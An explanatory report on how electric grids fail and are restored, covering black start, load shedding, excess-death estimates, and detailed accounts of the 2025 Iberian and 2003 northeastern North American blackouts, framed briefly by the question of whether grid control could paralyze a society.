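# Societal dependence on electric grids and recovery after large blackouts

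## What an electric grid does and the ways it can fail

An electric grid is the system of power plants, lines and switching equipment that produces electricity and delivers it to homes, businesses and public services. Most other services in a modern country depend on it. Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, and gas boilers need it for their fans and controls. Phone networks, card payments, hospitals and filling stations stop without it unless they have batteries or generators. How long can a society function without that supply? Some people now fear that an AI system could paralyze a society by controlling its grid, which would let it decide which equipment is on or off and so who has electricity. Would that control be enough?

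A city can lose power because an operator switched it off for two hours or because a storm flattened the lines that fed it. People at home could not tell which had happened for the first few minutes, but the work needed to restore power is different in each case.

### From the power plant to the socket

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official investigation of a 2003 blackout in North America, describes the usual layout of a grid. Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise it to several hundred thousand volts for the transmission grid, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power from large plants to whole regions, because a line at high voltage loses less energy as heat. Near a city, other transformers lower the voltage, and the distribution network carries the power along local lines to each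 customer. Both networks have to work, since a house whose local line is down cannot draw power from an intact transmission grid.

Two features of electricity make this system hard to run. First, the Task Force wrote that nobody could store it economically in large quantities, so plants had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Batteries have eased that constraint since 2004 but have not removed it. Second, alternating current spreads over every available path from the plants to the customers, with more flowing along paths of lower impedance (opposition to the flow). Operators cannot steer it with a valve, as they could a liquid in a pipe. When one line drops out, its share of the power moves onto the remaining lines at once, even if this overloads them. Operators relieve an overloaded line mainly by changing how much each power plant produces.

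### What frequency and voltage tell operators

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares each large grid to a single machine whose generators all turn in step (*Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document*, 2021). The machine's speed is the grid's frequency, the rate at which the current cycles, which is 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants supply, because the generators slow down, and it rises when the plants supply too much.

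Grid frequency varies slightly all the time. Most generators have governors, devices that feed in more power when frequency dips and less when it climbs, and operators adjust the plants' output through the day. A large drop is more serious because running far off normal speed can break turbine blades. Under the North American settings that the Task Force described, automatic equipment generally began to cut off blocks of customers at 59.3 hertz and cut off more as frequency fell further. At 57.5 hertz, about 4 percent below normal, the generators' own protective equipment would start to disconnect them from the grid.

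Frequency shows whether a whole grid has enough generation, while voltage, roughly the electrical pressure on a line, reflects local conditions. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that builds up the electric and magnetic fields inside motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power does not travel far on a heavily loaded grid, so nearby equipment has to supply or absorb it. If voltage drops too low, it damages motors and can keep falling. If it rises too high, electricity can arc across insulation.

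Voltage problems can black out a whole country. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the European association of transmission operators (ENTSO-E), traces the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal to a combination of factors that made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect one after another. ENTSO-E's expert panel had never before seen rising voltage play that part in a blackout on the continental European grid. A frequency near 50 hertz is therefore not enough to show that a grid is safe.

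Grid operators assume that equipment will break. The basic rule in North America, called the N-1 criterion, is that a grid must survive the sudden loss of its most important single plant or line. After such a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to get the grid ready to survive the next one. Large blackouts tend to begin when several losses occur before operators can do this.

### Why equipment disconnects to save itself

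Too much current can melt a conductor, and the wrong frequency can wreck a turbine. To prevent this, grid companies fit lines and plants with protective relays, which measure conditions and open a circuit breaker when the readings leave a safe range. A common type on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so this ratio drops sharply and the relay disconnects the line, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second.

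A badly overloaded line can produce much the same readings as a short circuit. On 14 August 2003, after several lines in northern Ohio had failed over the course of an hour, a relay disconnected a major line that had no short circuit. Its power moved to neighbouring lines, which changed their readings, and over the next five minutes relays of this kind, or others with similar settings, disconnected another thirteen important lines. The Task Force counted more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants that were lost within seven minutes of the first mistaken disconnection. It concluded that people cannot stop a cascade of this sort once it has started, which is plausible given how quickly this one spread.

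Automatic load shedding, which deliberately cuts off some customers to keep demand from exceeding supply, removed 10,648 megawatts of demand in New York and 7,800 in Ontario that afternoon. It could not prevent a blackout in either place, partly because power was surging back and forth across the region and partly because so many generators had already disconnected. The Task Force found that some of these generators had disconnected under conditions that did not justify it. Plant owners want settings tight enough to protect their generators, which conflicts with everyone else's interest in keeping those generators connected as long as possible.

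Tight protection settings disconnect generators, usually the most expensive units on a grid, before they are damaged. Generators that disconnect in time are in good condition to help restore the supply afterwards. A cascade can therefore black out a region in minutes, but it usually leaves nearly all of the hardware intact. Protection sometimes acts too late. After the Indian blackouts of July 2012, investigators found damaged machinery at several thermal power plants.

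Parts of a grid may still have power after a large blackout. In 2003, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces broke away as a power island, a section that runs on its own generators, and supply and demand came back into balance there. Islands like this help neighbouring areas restart.

### Four kinds of loss

Load shedding is the mildest kind of power loss in engineering terms, because the rest of the grid keeps running. Operators can restore a customer by closing a switch as soon as there is power to spare, so the cuts last as long as the shortage does. Operators often rotate the cuts, leaving each district without power for a few hours. Parts of Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week in 2003 before full power returned. A household that depends on electric heat loses it during a deliberate cut, just as it would in any other outage.

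Grid collapse is an uncontrolled shutdown in which nearly all generators in an area disconnect and the lines lose power. Even if no equipment is damaged, operators cannot switch the grid straight back on, because most large plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators must start with a few plants that can start unaided, a process called black start, or draw power from a neighbouring grid that is still running. They then reconnect plants and customers in small steps, keeping generation and demand in balance. Restoration takes hours or days. Digital Substation, a trade publication, citing ENTSO-E's final report, reported that it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain in 2025. In 2003, some parts of the United States waited four days for power.

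Recovery takes longer when equipment is physically destroyed, because crews must rebuild it before it can be restarted. Repairs to the distribution network are individually simple (a pole, a wire, a small transformer), but there may be tens of thousands of them, some on roads that trucks can't reach. The transmission grid may have only a few broken items, but each may be hard to replace. A large power transformer is custom-built and often weighs hundreds of tonnes, and few grid companies have a matching spare. Recovery can take weeks or many months, and its pace depends far more on crews, parts, money and access than on control-room operations.

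A fuel shortage leaves power plants and lines intact, but the plants have too little to burn. It usually begins as load shedding. If the grid collapses, operators can restart it, but they still won't have enough electricity for everyone. The shortage can end within days if a tanker arrives, or last for years if the country cannot pay for fuel or get it delivered.

One of these losses can also lead to another. A grid short of fuel has little in reserve, so one broken plant can make it collapse. A grid with destroyed substations may spend months supplying its remaining customers in turns. Any claim about what someone could do with control of a grid has to specify which of the four losses it refers to, because a plant can run again far sooner after being switched off than after being wrecked.

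### Counting the dead

Hours without power are a poor measure of a blackout's harm, because an hour on a mild afternoon counts the same as an hour on a freezing night. Deaths are a better measure but are hard to count.

Official counts include only the deaths that someone can trace to the outage. For the 2025 blackout, the count was seven in Spain and one in Portugal, according to Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Four of the eight died from carbon monoxide or fires linked to substitutes for grid power, such as generators, heaters and candles. A doctor can recognize such a death, but it is much harder to tell that a blackout contributed to the death of a heart patient whose ambulance came late. A review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, reports other likely causes that researchers proposed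 after the 2003 blackout in New York: physical exertion when lifts and subways stopped, and the closure of pharmacies. Outages can also endanger people who use electric medical equipment at home, who live in 7.6 percent of New York City's households according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Statisticians estimate excess deaths to try to capture all of this. They use records from earlier years to estimate how many people would have died in that place and season without the event, allowing for factors such as temperature and public holidays. They then subtract that estimate from the number who did die. The method's strength is that it requires no judgement about any single death. However, it cannot show why anyone died, and chance variation in daily deaths makes its estimates uncertain.

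Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that Spain had 167 excess deaths on the day of the 2025 blackout and the two days after it, with a 95 percent range of 28 to 300. Even the bottom of that range is four times the number of deaths on the official list. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a similar 147 for the same three days, using Spain's routine monitoring system. But their range ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so chance could explain the entire excess. When they compared the result with 162 spring days over six years, the three days that began with the blackout ranked only twelfth. The two teams also disagree about which age group suffered most.

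In the later study, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess deaths in Portugal, which lost power at the same moment, and none in Spain once they counted the full week. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, though counting more days also adds noise that can hide a small effect. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the official seven, but the best estimate of about 160 more has very wide error bars. One day without power in mild weather may be close to the smallest event this method can detect.

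*Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) found that during the 2003 blackout in New York City, deaths from disease rose by 25 percent, with a range of 12 to 41 percent, and accidental deaths rose by even more. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found little change in mortality and suggested that an outage's effect on health depends partly on its timing and cause.

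Deaths from a blackout are harder to count when a storm is also involved. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* reported Anderson and Bell's observation that hurricane death tolls typically include only direct deaths, such as drownings, even though the power usually fails as well. Official counts therefore usually understate a blackout's harm. An excess-death estimate for a hurricane includes people killed by the outage, but it also includes those who died because of blocked roads or ruined houses, so it is too broad to measure the effect of the blackout alone.

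### Six losses of power

Six cases cover the four kinds of loss and a range from hours to years:

- Spain and Portugal, 2025: a total grid collapse that left the equipment largely intact, and so a test of how fast operators can restart two countries from nothing.
- The northeastern United States and Ontario, 2003: a cascade that cut off an estimated 50 million people, some of them for four days, long enough to show what begins to fail after the first night.
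- Texas, 2021: load shedding during a winter freeze, ordered with the grid minutes from collapse, which shows how much harm deliberate cuts can do even when they save the system.
- Puerto Rico, 2017-2018: a hurricane wrecked the network and left people without power for months, the best evidence here on the pace of rebuilding.
- Cuba, 2024-2026: a grid without enough fuel, where operators can restart the system and still be unable to supply everyone.
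- Ukraine, 2015-2026: a grid under deliberate attack, which shows how long a society can keep going while an enemy damages equipment that crews are trying to repair.

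## Spain and Portugal, 2025: restarting a grid from nothing in a day

Monday 28 April 2025 was mild and sunny on the Iberian Peninsula. At half past twelve, mainland Spain was using 25,184 megawatts, an ordinary amount for the season. Three and a half minutes later, neither mainland Spain nor mainland Portugal had a working grid. Nearly all the equipment was intact, but almost none of it was running, and operators had to restart both grids from that position. (All times below are Spanish time, an hour ahead of Lisbon.)

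### How rising voltage shut down two countries

In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth between regions of the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting Spain's exports and switching on more lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report by ENTSO-E's expert panel, explains that these measures also raised voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they use, and more lines were now sharing less power. From 12:32 voltage climbed across the transmission grid. At one substation it rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds.

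Generators then disconnected in three groups within about 20 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing slides, puts the first loss at 12:32:57, when 355 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed almost at once by 928 megawatts across five provinces. These plants had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of grid voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

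Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and the rules required some generators to stay connected only up to that same level, which left very little margin for error. Other generators disconnected too early. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the transmission grid near the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer's protection acted, within the normal European range of 380 to 420. Operators also had to switch shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

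Frequency began to collapse only after many generators had disconnected. Automatic load shedding first disconnected pumps at hydroelectric storage plants and then cut off customers in six steps, as frequency fell from 49 to 48 hertz. Frequency passed all six thresholds in under a second and a half. The panel found that the load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers unloads the lines, which tends to raise voltage further, and does not remove surplus reactive power.

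The last generator on the Spanish mainland stopped just before 12:33:30. Voltage had been more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). That was too short to count as a voltage violation on the European incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds.

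The panel's simulations indicate that even much higher inertia (the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency) would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe, although many commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia or on renewable energy. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, adds that Spain's renewable plants could control voltage but were not required to. Spain's grid operator had already asked for that rule to change and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

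### How operators restart a dead grid

One way to restart a grid is to start a plant that needs no outside power, usually a hydroelectric one. The water is already stored uphill, a battery can run the controls and open the gates, and the generator can be turning within minutes. A gas turbine can also start alone if it has a diesel engine or battery to spin its shaft. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, lists 17 gigawatts of hydroelectric capacity in Spain, plus 3.3 gigawatts of pumped storage. Spain had only 0.023 gigawatts of grid batteries.

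**Send power to larger plants.** The first plant sends power along a chosen route of lines to a larger one to run its pumps, fans and controls. The larger plant may still need hours to heat up. Minutes before the collapse, Spain's grid operator had been looking for another thermal plant in the south to help control voltage. The fastest one available could start in an hour and a half only because it was still hot from running until nine that morning. Operators restore power to nuclear plants early, but these plants are among the last to generate again. Spain's four running reactors shut down safely, with diesel generators powering their cooling, and took no part in the restoration.

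Restarting a grid involves energizing lines that have no customers at the far end. Such a line acts like a capacitor and raises its own voltage. For a simple unloaded line at 50 hertz, the voltage at the open end is about 1/cos(θ) times the voltage at the supplied end, where θ grows by roughly 6 degrees per 100 kilometres. On a 300-kilometre line, θ is 18 degrees and the factor is 1.05, so if a plant holds its end at 400 kilovolts, the other end reaches about 420, the top of the normal European range. The voltage at the plant's end may rise too, because a small plant can absorb only so much of the reactive power that the line produces. Operators limit these rises by energizing short sections, running the plant a little below normal voltage, and connecting reactors or some customers early.

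**Add customers in small blocks.** Each block slows the generators, and by how much depends on a setting called droop. Droop is the fall in frequency, as a percentage of normal, that would make a generator's governor take it from zero to full output. With 5 percent droop on a 50-hertz grid, that fall is 2.5 hertz. Suppose a 200-megawatt hydroelectric unit is running alone and operators connect customers who draw 20 megawatts:

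Fall in frequency = 0.05 × 50 × (20 ÷ 200) = 0.25 hertz

The power island settles at 49.75 hertz. Operators then raise the plant's power setting to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz before they add the next block. Without this correction, ten such blocks would use up the unit's full output and leave the island at 47.5 hertz, the lowest frequency at which Spanish rules require generators to stay connected.

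Frequency dips further before settling at the 0.25 hertz drop, because water takes several seconds to speed up in a plant's pipes. Until then, the only extra energy comes from the spinning machine. If the machine stores energy equal to three seconds of full output, a typical amount, frequency at first falls by about 0.8 hertz per second. A common rule of thumb in North America therefore limits each block to about 5 percent of the generating capacity already running, which would be 10 megawatts here.

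Even a 10-megawatt block may draw more than 10 megawatts when it is reconnected, because of cold load pickup. Normally, the fridges, water heaters and air conditioners on a feeder (a local line serving one area) switch on and off at different times, so only some of them draw power at any moment. After hours without supply, nearly all of them start together. A feeder that usually draws 10 megawatts can then draw 20, which lowers the frequency by 0.25 hertz instead of the 0.125 the operator expected. Demand may take from half an hour to several hours to return to normal.

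The same surprise matters much less on a larger island. If every generator has 5 percent droop, the fall in frequency is:

| Generating capacity running | Feeder draws 10 MW, as expected | Feeder draws 20 MW, after a long outage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 0.125 Hz | 0.25 Hz |
| 1,000 MW | 0.025 Hz | 0.05 Hz |
| 25,000 MW | 0.001 Hz | 0.002 Hz |

Restoration is therefore slowest at the beginning, when each island is small and an operator has to wait and make corrections after connecting each block of load. Once an island has thousands of megawatts running, the operator can reconnect a whole town at once.

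Rooftop solar panels complicate restoration in a way that older plans did not have to handle. A district might need 20 megawatts and have 15 megawatts of rooftop solar. When its supply returns, it draws the full 20 from the grid, because panels typically wait a few minutes before restarting. The panels then restart automatically, and the district suddenly draws only 5. On the 200-megawatt island, that drop raises frequency by about 0.19 hertz without any action by the control room.

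Operators have to synchronize two islands before connecting them. Islands running at 49.9 and 50.1 hertz drift in and out of step every five seconds. Operators adjust one until the frequencies and voltages nearly match, then close the connecting switch when the two are in step. Closing it at the wrong moment sends a surge between them that can damage generator shafts or make both islands collapse. After they join, one operator has to control frequency for the whole island, or plants at opposite ends may counteract each other's adjustments.

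### Spain's afternoon and night

The French grid was still running, so Spain could begin restoring power without waiting for a plant that could start alone. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, the first substation came back at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, when power from France reached Hernani in the Basque Country. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) gives the most detailed timetable of what followed. Power arrived from Morocco at 13:04, and at 13:07 operators reconnected the first customers, a block of 31 megawatts near the French border. Power from France reached Catalonia at 13:35. The Basque Country, Catalonia and the south were now separate powered islands, each connected to a neighbouring country's working grid.

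The plan also called for hydroelectric plants to start islands in seven zones. Eight black-start islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), which cites the panel's earlier factual report. But many attempts failed. Power Magazine reports that operators in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia could not build up a grid from local plants and had to bring in power from a neighbouring zone.

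At 14:34 the Moroccan link disconnected, and operators had to restart the southern island, which they had begun an hour and a half earlier. By 14:46, every nuclear plant had a confirmed outside supply for its essential equipment. The first thermal plant joined the grid at 15:14.

By about 17:00 Red Eléctrica had announced that power was back in parts of ten regions, but much of the area in those regions was still without electricity. The main electrical islands began to merge only at 17:49, when the Basque island joined one based on the Duero river. The southern island joined them at 19:32, and Catalonia at 19:53. After that, operators were working with one large grid firmly connected to the rest of Europe.

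At around 23:00, more than ten hours after the collapse, Spain was meeting about half of its demand. (The Government of Spain gives two times for this milestone, 22:30 and 23:32.) Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, put the figure at 51 percent, with 70 percent of transmission substations live, so customers around a live substation could still be without power. Distribution companies had to reconnect them in blocks, and only as fast as power plants came back. Thirteen thermal units were running at 21:20 and 31 at 03:09. Gas plants eventually supplied about 12 gigawatts.

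All of Spain's transmission substations were live by 04:00, and operators had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00. Published figures for the length of the Spanish blackout range from 16 to 18 hours, mostly because they use different end points. The transmission grid was fully restored after about 16 hours, but the last homes got power back later. Power plants took even longer to recover. Linnert and colleagues found that at noon on 29 April, solar plants were delivering only about half of what forecasters had expected for that day. Operators lifted the state of emergency at 14:36.

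France sent up to 2 gigawatts and Morocco 900 megawatts, according to Linnert and colleagues. Together that is about 11 percent of the demand that Spain had lost, so most of the electricity had to come from Spain's own plants. The links mattered more than that share suggests, because they provided the first power within minutes and because the generators of continental Europe helped hold the frequency steady in an island tied to France. Connecting a feeder there was closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Given how many of Spain's own black starts failed, the restoration would probably have taken a good deal longer without the links, though nobody can say by how many hours.

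The panel also identified several causes of delay. Some black-start units were hard to start. Operators struggled to keep islands stable as solar and wind plants they could not control came back, and they often could not monitor small generators. Transmission operators' control rooms kept their phone lines, but voice systems failed at distribution companies and power plants. Public mobile networks could not fill the gap because the batteries on their masts were running down. Without a phone connection, an operator cannot easily tell a plant's staff how much power to produce or when to connect.

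### Portugal's six hours alone

Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, which had also lost power. The Portuguese grid operator, REN, had contracts with two plants that could start without power from the grid. One was Tapada do Outeiro, a 990-megawatt gas plant near Porto that no longer sold power commercially and served only as a reserve. The other was Castelo de Bode, a 159-megawatt hydroelectric plant in the centre of the country.

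Both black starts eventually succeeded, but Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported that some attempts failed and operators had to rebuild islands. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) described a "very gradual process" of reconnecting customers once the plants were producing, first near the two plants and then in neighbouring areas. Hospitals, security forces, airports, railways and roads had priority.

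Portugal ran on these electrical islands until 18:36, when Spain energized a line across the border with power from France. The two countries had been disconnected for six hours. Six more cross-border lines returned to service in the next four hours. A faulty switch delayed an eighth until 02:37.

Restoration sped up once the lines were live, although Portugal's own islands had also been growing all afternoon. In the evening, REN's *Power has already reached substations in Carregado and Sacavém* (2025) reported that 750,000 consumers were connected and every substation in Greater Porto was working, but supply had only just reached the substations needed to feed Lisbon. By 23:00 (10:00 p.m. in Lisbon), about 2.5 million consumers were connected and 85 of 89 substations were live, according to REN's *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025). The transmission grid was fully restored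 at 00:22.

Portugal therefore finished almost four hours before Spain, even though it had started with no live neighbour. But Spain had lost more than four times as much demand, 25,638 megawatts against 5,900, and Portugal was connected to Spain for nearly half of its restoration, so the finishing times do not show that starting alone is faster. The early hours are a fairer comparison. With help from France, Spain had customers connected 34 minutes after the collapse, while Portugal still depended on getting a plant to start. Portugal's two plants did start, though, and they were enough for a small country to build up a grid that was ready to rejoin Europe's when the line came live.

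ECO News' *Government targets two power plants for black start function* reported that, the day after the blackout, Prime Minister Luís Montenegro called Portugal's two black-start plants "insufficient" and said he wanted to add two hydroelectric plants, Baixo Sabor and Alqueva. *Package of Measures to Strengthen the Security of the National Electric System* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, gives January 2026 as the government's date for having all four available. The energy regulator also instructed REN to contract two more.

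Some people in the industry doubt that adding black-start plants will help much. In Lusa (2026), the energy executive Pedro Amaral Jorge argued that more of them make restoration more complicated, because operators have to synchronize each one with the rest, and a mistake could bring down what they have already restored. Spain's experience partly supports him, since operators there needed until the evening to merge the islands. But Spain's failed starts are also a reason to have spares. If one of Portugal's two plants had failed, half the country would have had to wait for power from the other half or from Spain. Four plants seem better than two, as long as operators do not feel obliged to start an island from each.

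Konstantinoudis and Riou found clear excess deaths only in Spain. Portugal has far fewer people, so a similar effect there would be harder to distinguish from chance. Portugal's blackout was also shorter, but that may not explain the difference, since both countries lost power for most of a day.

### What the panel wants operators to practise

To address what went wrong with restoration that afternoon, the panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years. These should cover both starting the plant and the harder job of running an isolated section of the grid afterwards. They should also use different kinds of demand, such as pumps or batteries, because a plant that starts perfectly with nothing connected may still fail when its first few thousand homes come on. Other countries have had problems with black-start plants too. In Texas, several were out of action during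 the 2021 freeze, when the grid nearly collapsed.

The panel also wants clear rules for when solar panels may reconnect, so that operators do not energize a district full of them too early and lose the island. It recommends joint training at least every three years for transmission operators, distribution companies and major plants, including practice at merging islands and deciding who controls frequency. Grid operators and key plants should also have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that do not depend on public telephone networks, according to the panel.

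All of these measures use existing technology, and most cost much less than a new power line. The communications proposal may be the most valuable. Spain took about 18 hours to restore nearly all of its demand, so a phone system with a few hours of battery would have failed less than halfway through the restoration. The recommendations are voluntary, though, and the panel has no role in checking whether anyone carries them out.

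### Britain's deadline

Britain has gone beyond recommendations and set time limits for restoring power. The government's 2021 Electricity System Restoration Standard requires the national grid operator to be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all demand nationwide within five days. The original direction gave the operator until 31 December 2026 to reach that capability.

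Spain and Portugal would have met both British limits with hours to spare. Spain restored 99.95 percent of its demand in less time than Britain allows for 60 percent. Britain would start from a worse position, though, so its standard is more ambitious than this comparison suggests. Its links to neighbouring countries are direct-current cables, which do not tie its frequency to theirs. Some newer cables can energize a dead grid from the far end, but many older ones work only when the grids at both ends are live. In most of Britain, operators would probably have to begin as Portugal did, with plants that can start without power from the grid.

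The requirement for every region is sensible for the same reason. A national average could hide a city where the local black start had failed and neighbouring areas had no power to spare. Britain has never had to restart its whole grid, so evidence that it can meet the standard must come from tests, exercises and computer models. Spain had a plan for seven zones too, but local starts failed in much of the country in 2025.

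## The northeastern United States and Ontario, 2003: what one to four days cost

The blackout of Thursday 14 August 2003 cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand across eight American states and Ontario, more than twice what Spain lost in 2025. It began just after four o'clock on a hot afternoon. Some towns had power again by evening, while others waited days. The outage lasted long enough for water systems to lose pressure and for some backup generators to fail. Researchers have used New York City's death records to estimate how many people the blackout killed there.

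### A control room without alarms

FirstEnergy, the company that ran the grid in northern Ohio, relied on software that alerted its operators when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this software stalled shortly after 14:14 Eastern time, almost two hours before the cascade. FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn that the software had failed. The server running the software failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Support staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again.

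Starting at 15:05, FirstEnergy lost three major lines when they touched trees the company had failed to trim. American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, phoned three times between 14:35 and 15:45 about trouble on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm, and they trusted their outdated picture of the grid over what callers told them. The control system was still collecting correct readings, so operators who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the grid screen by screen, though slowly. According to the Task Force, the last chance to avert the cascade came just before 16:06. By 16:13 tens of millions of people had no power.

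### Why some places waited hours and others days

Most of the equipment was intact, as it was after the Iberian collapse. How long a town waited for power depended largely on whether a live section of grid was nearby and how soon power plants could restart.

New York State lost 22,984 megawatts of load, about 80 percent of demand, according to the *Interim Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by NYISO, which operates the state's transmission grid. The western part of the state kept power as an electrical island serving about 5,700 megawatts of demand. Its main supplies were large hydroelectric plants on the Niagara and St. Lawrence rivers, some of them on the Ontario side, and a direct-current link from Quebec. The southeast, including New York City and Long Island, had a generation shortfall of more than 6,000 megawatts and had effectively lost all power by 16:20.

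Operators in New York and Ontario could restore power from the western island's live lines, so they did not have to rely on black starts alone. But the island's frequency and voltage swung widely at first, and reconnecting too many customers could have made it collapse. NYISO therefore prioritized joining it to the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers eastern North America, most of which was still running. A first attempt at 18:02 failed because the two frequencies were too far apart. Operators changed which customers the island was supplying and connected it at 19:07. The larger grid then held the frequency steady while they extended live lines toward New York City.

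| Time | Hours since the collapse | Share of New York State's demand restored |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 8 | about 40% |
| 04:00 Friday | 12 | about 60% |
| 08:00 Friday | 16 | about 64% |
| 22:30 Friday | 30 | 100% |

Restoration nearly stopped on Friday morning because people woke up and used more electricity before enough power plants had returned. At 09:33 NYISO ordered local companies to cut off 300 megawatts of demand again, so some customers lost the power they had just got back, for up to about an hour. Two transmission routes toward the city had been live since the previous evening. The shortage of generation probably explains much of why New York took about 30 hours to restore power when Spain restored a larger loss in about 18, even though New York started with part of its grid still running.

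The local companies reported that all their customers were connected by 22:30. Cyprus Mail's *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 New York blackout* reported that some pockets of the city had no power for as long as four days. Both could be true if local faults kept individual buildings or streets dark after the grid had recovered.

Nuclear plants returned especially slowly. After a reactor shuts down, xenon-135 builds up in its fuel for several hours and absorbs the neutrons needed to restart the chain reaction. The xenon then decays, with a half-life of about nine hours. Ontario's reactors use natural uranium, which leaves them little spare capacity to overcome it. If operators cannot restart one within about half an hour, they typically have to wait a day and a half or more. American reactors use enriched fuel and are less limited by xenon, but their operators still need reliable power from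 outside the plant and must check the plant before restarting.

A reactor can avoid the xenon delay by running at reduced power while disconnected from the grid. Three of the four reactors at Ontario's Bruce B plant did this and were supplying the grid again within five hours. Operators can keep such a reactor running despite the xenon by withdrawing adjuster rods, which normally absorb some of its neutrons. The Task Force recommended that Canada's nuclear regulator ask the province's two nuclear operators to review their procedures and training for using these rods. That recommendation suggests that better preparation might have kept more reactors available.

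Ontario got a large share of its electricity from nuclear plants, so it was still short of generation after its transmission lines were live. This shortage caused the province's long spell of rolling power cuts. Canada's economic output fell 0.7 percent in August, equivalent to about five hours of national production. The country also lost 18.9 million working hours, and Ontario's manufacturing shipments fell by 2.3 billion Canadian dollars. Estimates of the cost to the United States, where the blackout affected far more people, ranged from 4 to 10 billion US dollars.

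### What stopped in the cities

In Cleveland and Detroit, electric pumps stopped and the water supply lost pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because dirty water can seep into pipes through leaks that normally only let water out. Officials told about four million people served by Detroit's system to boil their water until 18 August, two days after the local electricity company had restored power to its last customers. The disruption can last well beyond the blackout because a water utility has to refill and flush its pipes and then test samples before it can declare the water safe.

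New York City's water reaches most lower floors by gravity from reservoirs in the hills, but taller buildings need their own pumps. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that these pumps stopped in buildings of more than six floors. Refrigerators and lifts stopped too. An older person on the fifteenth floor might therefore have had to carry water up the stairs, while taps on the third floor still worked.

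The subway stopped with passengers on board, and rescuers freed people from lifts about 800 times, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. Buses and ferries were the only public transport left for many commuters. Airports in the affected area closed immediately. Canada's Via Rail, which used diesel trains, kept most of its services running, but most trains between New York and other cities on the electrified Northeast Corridor could not run. Landline phones generally worked, though some circuits were overloaded. Mobile service was worse because some masts lost power.

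Some hospitals had trouble with their backup generators. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet quoting the New York Times, reported that Jamaica Hospital in Queens temporarily lost one of its two main generators but still took patients from three other hospitals with worse problems. The hospital's president said that "everybody is blowing generators," which shows his alarm but not how many hospitals had failures.

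People who depended on electric medical equipment at home also needed help. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, examined emergency calls across New York City and visits to Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. Ambulance calls for breathing and heart problems rose significantly, and patients came to Montefiore because their breathing devices had failed. Hospitals therefore had to treat people who would normally have managed at home, while some hospitals were short of power themselves.

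### How many people died in New York

To estimate the deaths caused by the blackout, Anderson and Bell used a Poisson regression, a standard model for daily counts, with New York City data from 1987 to 2005. In simplified form:

log(expected deaths on a day) = season and long-term trend + weather + β × B

B is 1 on the blackout days and 0 on every other day, so e^β is the ratio of actual to expected deaths during the blackout. A ratio of 1.25 means a 25 percent rise. Daily deaths vary more than they would under a basic Poisson model, so Anderson and Bell allowed for extra variation, which widens the ranges to better reflect the uncertainty.

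Deaths from disease rose by an estimated 25 percent, and accidental deaths by an estimated 122 percent, with a 95 percent range of 28 to 287 percent. In total, there were about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28 percent. According to Cyprus Mail, 12 were accidental, 38 were from cardiovascular disease, 3 from respiratory disease and 37 from other conditions.

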